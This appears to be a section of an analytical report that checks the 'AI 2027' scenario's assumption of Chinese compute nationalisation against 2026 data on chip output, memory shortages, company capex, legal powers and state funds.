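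Without this pooling, China would fall much further behind in the story. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives China about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips and the United States about 75%, but argues that the share a country concentrates in a single project is what counts. DeepSeek had barely 1%. If China put 10% of the world's chips into one project, it could stay fairly close to an American leader with 15–20%. The group thought this was generous to China, because it has China combine its computing quickly while American companies hardly combine theirs.

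| Assumption in the scenario | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China has about 12% of the world's AI computing | About 11% |
| Chinese chips are about three years behind | Three to four years behind |
| The leading US company spends $40 billion on computing in 2026 | OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion |
| Beijing starts nationalising AI research in mid-2026 | No public sign of it |
| Nearly half of China's AI computing serves one project | Rival companies still run their own |
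| Over 80% of new chips go to one zone | Chips go to many companies and regions |

The hardware assumptions have held up well. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives 11% as a plausible figure for China's share, close to a recent estimate of 11.5% based on power capacity. The $40 billion figure comes from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

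The political assumptions have proved less accurate. Caixin Global's *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* (2026) reports that Beijing plans electricity and computing together, and that in May 2026 four government bodies set a 2027 target for a secure, green energy system for AI. But Beijing is spreading the data centres across several regions.

The scenario may just be early. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the 15 months from April 2025 to nationalisation in July 2026 would stretch to about March 2027. However, the 65% describes AI progress, and party leaders may not act on the same schedule.

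### An estimate from the 2026 budgets

Suppose Beijing had decided in January 2026 to take what it could of that year's capital spending by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. Their capex should come to about $101 billion, with ByteDance at its May plan. Every percentage in the four middle rows below is an assumption (dollar amounts in billions):

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies' capex | $101 | $101 | $101 |
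| Share for servers and networks, not buildings or land | 65% | 75% | 85% |
| Share of that equipment in mainland China | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Share free of contracts that the state would honour | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Share not needed by paying customers and existing services | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Left for a national programme | $6 | $18 | $42 |
| Programme as a share of capex | 6% | 18% | 41% |

The low figure for equipment is Alphabet's, and the Chinese share is probably higher because of cheaper buildings and ByteDance's leases. The foreign share is a guess based on the roughly two gigawatts that Chinese companies lease abroad. The third percentage is rough because the companies publish too little about their contracts. Even a binding contract might not protect the equipment, since officials could let a company pay its supplier and then redirect the servers to the programme.

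The result depends most on the share of computing left to customers. Dean put the portion of Chinese computing devoted to AGI development in late 2024 at 20% in one passage and 40% in another. These figures are the basis for the low and middle cases. In the high case, officials make the companies turn away a third of the customer use preserved in the middle case. That change alone would raise the middle result from $18 billion to $27 billion.

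If ByteDance instead spent $70 billion, the three results would be $8 billion, $25 billion and $58 billion. Only the high case comes near the scenario's "almost half", and it would seriously damage the companies' cloud businesses.

OpenAI's $50 billion could secure far more computing than the $42 billion, because OpenAI rents much of its computing and a year's rent is much less than the price of the machines. If machines pay for themselves in three years, as Alibaba's chief executive expects, $50 billion would rent machines worth up to $150 billion for a year. Dean expected 28% of a leading lab's computing to serve customers in 2026, which would leave about $108 billion worth for training, research and other internal work.

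The Chinese programme would have 5%, 17% or 39% of that amount in the three cases. The four companies also spent about $100 billion from 2023 to 2025, and taking the same shares of that older equipment would roughly double the programme. In the middle case it would then have about a third of what OpenAI uses internally, before allowing for the age of the machines or the quality of Chinese chips.

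### The shortage of chips and memory

A programme with $18 billion would have trouble spending it. If two-thirds went on processors, that $12 billion would equal all the AI chip revenue Huawei expected in 2026, according to *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (Tom's Hardware). More money would mostly raise prices. Huawei's Ascend 950PR sold for around 60,000 yuan at the start of the year and now costs more than 80,000, according to TrendForce, citing Reuters.

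Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI processors in 2026:

| Processor | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei's 2026 chip output can do as many calculations as 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's 2026 output, which equals about 23 million H100s. In the AI 2027 website's summary, China's zone has 10% of the world's AI computing. Under Dean's forecast of the world total, that share would be four million H100-equivalents, or more than four years of Huawei's production at the 2026 rate. China's supply in the scenario also includes smuggled Taiwanese chips.

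Half of Huawei's processors are poorly suited to training. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model reads a user's prompt, because that work needs less memory speed.

The scarce part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before Washington restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei had not said where its HBM came from.

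CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is the best hope for producing HBM, but its yields are low. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates that about 35% of its HBM chips work and 70% of the stacks survive assembly, so only about a quarter of the potential output is usable. Ordinary memory also gives CXMT higher profits and more than three times as many bits per wafer (the silicon disc from which chips are cut). State investors hold over 30% of the company, yet at the end of 2025 it used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. The paper's forecast of 100,000 a month in 2028 already allows for some government pressure. Officials could order a faster switch, but an order can't fix the low yields.

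Processor production looks less tight on paper. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively puts SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, at 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. At most 20,000 of those would be enough for millions of Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. But SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with three at its Taiwanese rival TSMC, so an order placed in January would produce nothing until September. Huawei also competes for SMIC's wafers with Cambricon, which wanted to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*). Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

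Software problems would further reduce the useful total. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. A national programme would also face the mix of incompatible chips that makes it hard to schedule work on the national computing network.

Pooling could still help if a central planner gave one laboratory all the Nvidia processors for training and used the Chinese ones to serve users of Qwen, Doubao and WorkBuddy. The country would then have a larger training cluster without buying more chips, but the companies that gave up their Nvidia chips would probably have to abandon their own best models.

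### Legal and practical means

Beijing could try to take control in several ways. The effects below are judgements, since it has never tried any of them on AI computing at this scale:

| Means | Revenue | Share prices | Lenders | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation law | Falls sharply | Collapse | May demand early repayment | Many try to leave |
| State purchasing | Rises or holds steady | Little change | Reassured | Stay with their employers |
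| Joint venture | Falls as servers leave | Fall, depending on the terms | Want guarantees | Rival teams must merge |
| Priority orders for chips | Grows more slowly | Moderate fall | Slightly warier | Must adapt to fewer chips |

The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 is the most forceful option. If China's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is threatened, the national legislature's standing committee can decide to mobilise, and officials may then requisition civilian property, presumably including servers. They must return the property after use and compensate the owner for direct losses.

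If officials took 25% of Alibaba's cloud servers, the company could lose about 15 billion yuan in quarterly revenue, and compensation might not cover the loss of customers who never came back. Loan agreements commonly treat a government seizure of assets as a default, so ByteDance's banks could demand repayment. The law also lets officials call up civilians, but mainly to support the armed forces or limit war damage, so it is poorly suited to recruiting AI researchers. Foreign governments would probably take a public mobilisation as preparation for war.

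State purchasing would be much gentler. Buying the middle case's $18 billion of equipment would cost about 120 billion yuan, or 10% of the government's 2025 science and technology budget, which China Banking News puts at 1.24 trillion yuan. Beijing could also rent the machines. This would still push out other customers while chips are short, but the companies would earn money and their engineers would keep their jobs and share options.

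In a joint venture, the companies would exchange servers and staff for shares in a common laboratory. They would have to agree on what each contribution was worth, and a Zhenwu server that suits Alibaba's software may be worth much less to Tencent. The laboratory's model would also compete with Qwen and Doubao. If the government gave that model away to speed up adoption, the companies' shares would be worth little. Officials could force an agreement, but they would have more trouble making Alibaba send its best researchers.

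Priority orders would change who gets new chips but leave existing chips with their owners. Article 494 of China's Civil Code gives such orders some legal basis. It requires companies to sign contracts, in line with their duties under other laws, when the government assigns state purchasing tasks for disaster relief, epidemic control or "other needs". Officials might not need to cite it, because Huawei, SMIC and CXMT all depend on government support and informal requests could decide who gets the next delivery. Tencent, which buys its chips from others, would suffer more than Alibaba or Baidu.

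### State funds for chips and AI

The state's best-known chip fund, the Big Fund, has had three rounds. Leia Wang puts them at 138.7 billion yuan for the first, 204 billion for the second in 2019 and 344 billion for the third in 2024. The total, 687 billion yuan, is almost exactly what the four technology companies will spend on capex in 2026, using ByteDance's May plan for its share. The dedicated AI fund has 60 billion yuan. A national venture fund has 100 billion, which officials hope will attract a trillion yuan from regional governments and private investors.

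Government guidance funds, which invest in line with industrial policy, together have 7.7 trillion yuan of committed capital, more than eleven times the four companies' 2026 capex. But this total covers many industries and about two decades, and much of it has only been promised. The money also reaches companies through several layers of investors. Wang found that a national fund may plan to wait 15 or 20 years for results, while the local officials who choose the investments change jobs every three to five years and want results before they leave. These officials often require a company to invest in their area. Private fund managers add clauses that force a start-up to buy back their shares if it misses a deadline. A pooled AGI programme that raised its money this way could easily end up split among a dozen local laboratories.

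CXMT had a more patient backer. In 2016 the city of Hefei provided 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for the project's first phase. It also helped bring suppliers to the area and kept investing through almost a decade of losses. CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025, when it still had accumulated losses of about 36.7 billion yuan. State money can therefore build an industry that private investors would have abandoned, if one backer stays with it long enough. But this took ten years, and CXMT started with foreign patents and experienced engineers. Its profits came from ordinary memory during a worldwide shortage, while the HBM that an AGI programme needs is still barely in production.

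### Taking the new chips and leaving the companies alone

Beijing could avoid most of the damage to the technology companies by controlling only where new chips go. It would need a few manufacturers to cooperate, and the technology companies would keep their customers, chip designs and existing servers. Much of the pooling in *AI 2027* works this way.

If officials had sent one laboratory 80% of the 750,000 Ascend 910C and 950DT processors that Huawei was due to make in 2026, those 600,000 chips would have cost about 70 billion yuan at recent prices. That is a little more than the AI fund and about a tenth of the four companies' capex. Servers, networks and buildings would cost extra. The state could pay for the chips and accept that other customers would have to wait.

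The laboratory would have the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s. That is more than the 250,000 that Dean estimates OpenAI used on average in 2024, but only a tenth of what a leading American company is forecast to have in 2026. Running at 30% of peak speed for 100 days, the chips could perform about 10²⁷ calculations, 50 times as many as *AI 2027* gives for training GPT-4. No Chinese company has publicly shown that it can train a leading model on that many Ascend chips, and DeepSeek's failure suggests that 30% may be optimistic. But with the government's backing, engineers could spend a year getting the software to work, while a company with impatient customers might not be able to wait that long.

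China may already have missed its chance to match the computing of a leading American AI company. A contributor to the forum discussion *Comprehensive up-to-date resources on the Chinese Communist* calculated that 2.1 million dies from TSMC could go into a single system of about 2.5 gigawatts. In principle, that system might have equalled one such company's computing in late 2026. Huawei has since used much of its stockpile of foreign components in processors for many customers, so officials would have to collect the finished machines from their owners.

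The same policy would bring in far more computing power later if Chinese memory production grows. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to reach only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it relies on Chinese HBM. But under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make 12–18 million in 2030, at least 13 times as many as in 2026. A government that expects AGI in the 2030s would probably gain more from building memory factories first than from taking Alibaba's servers now.
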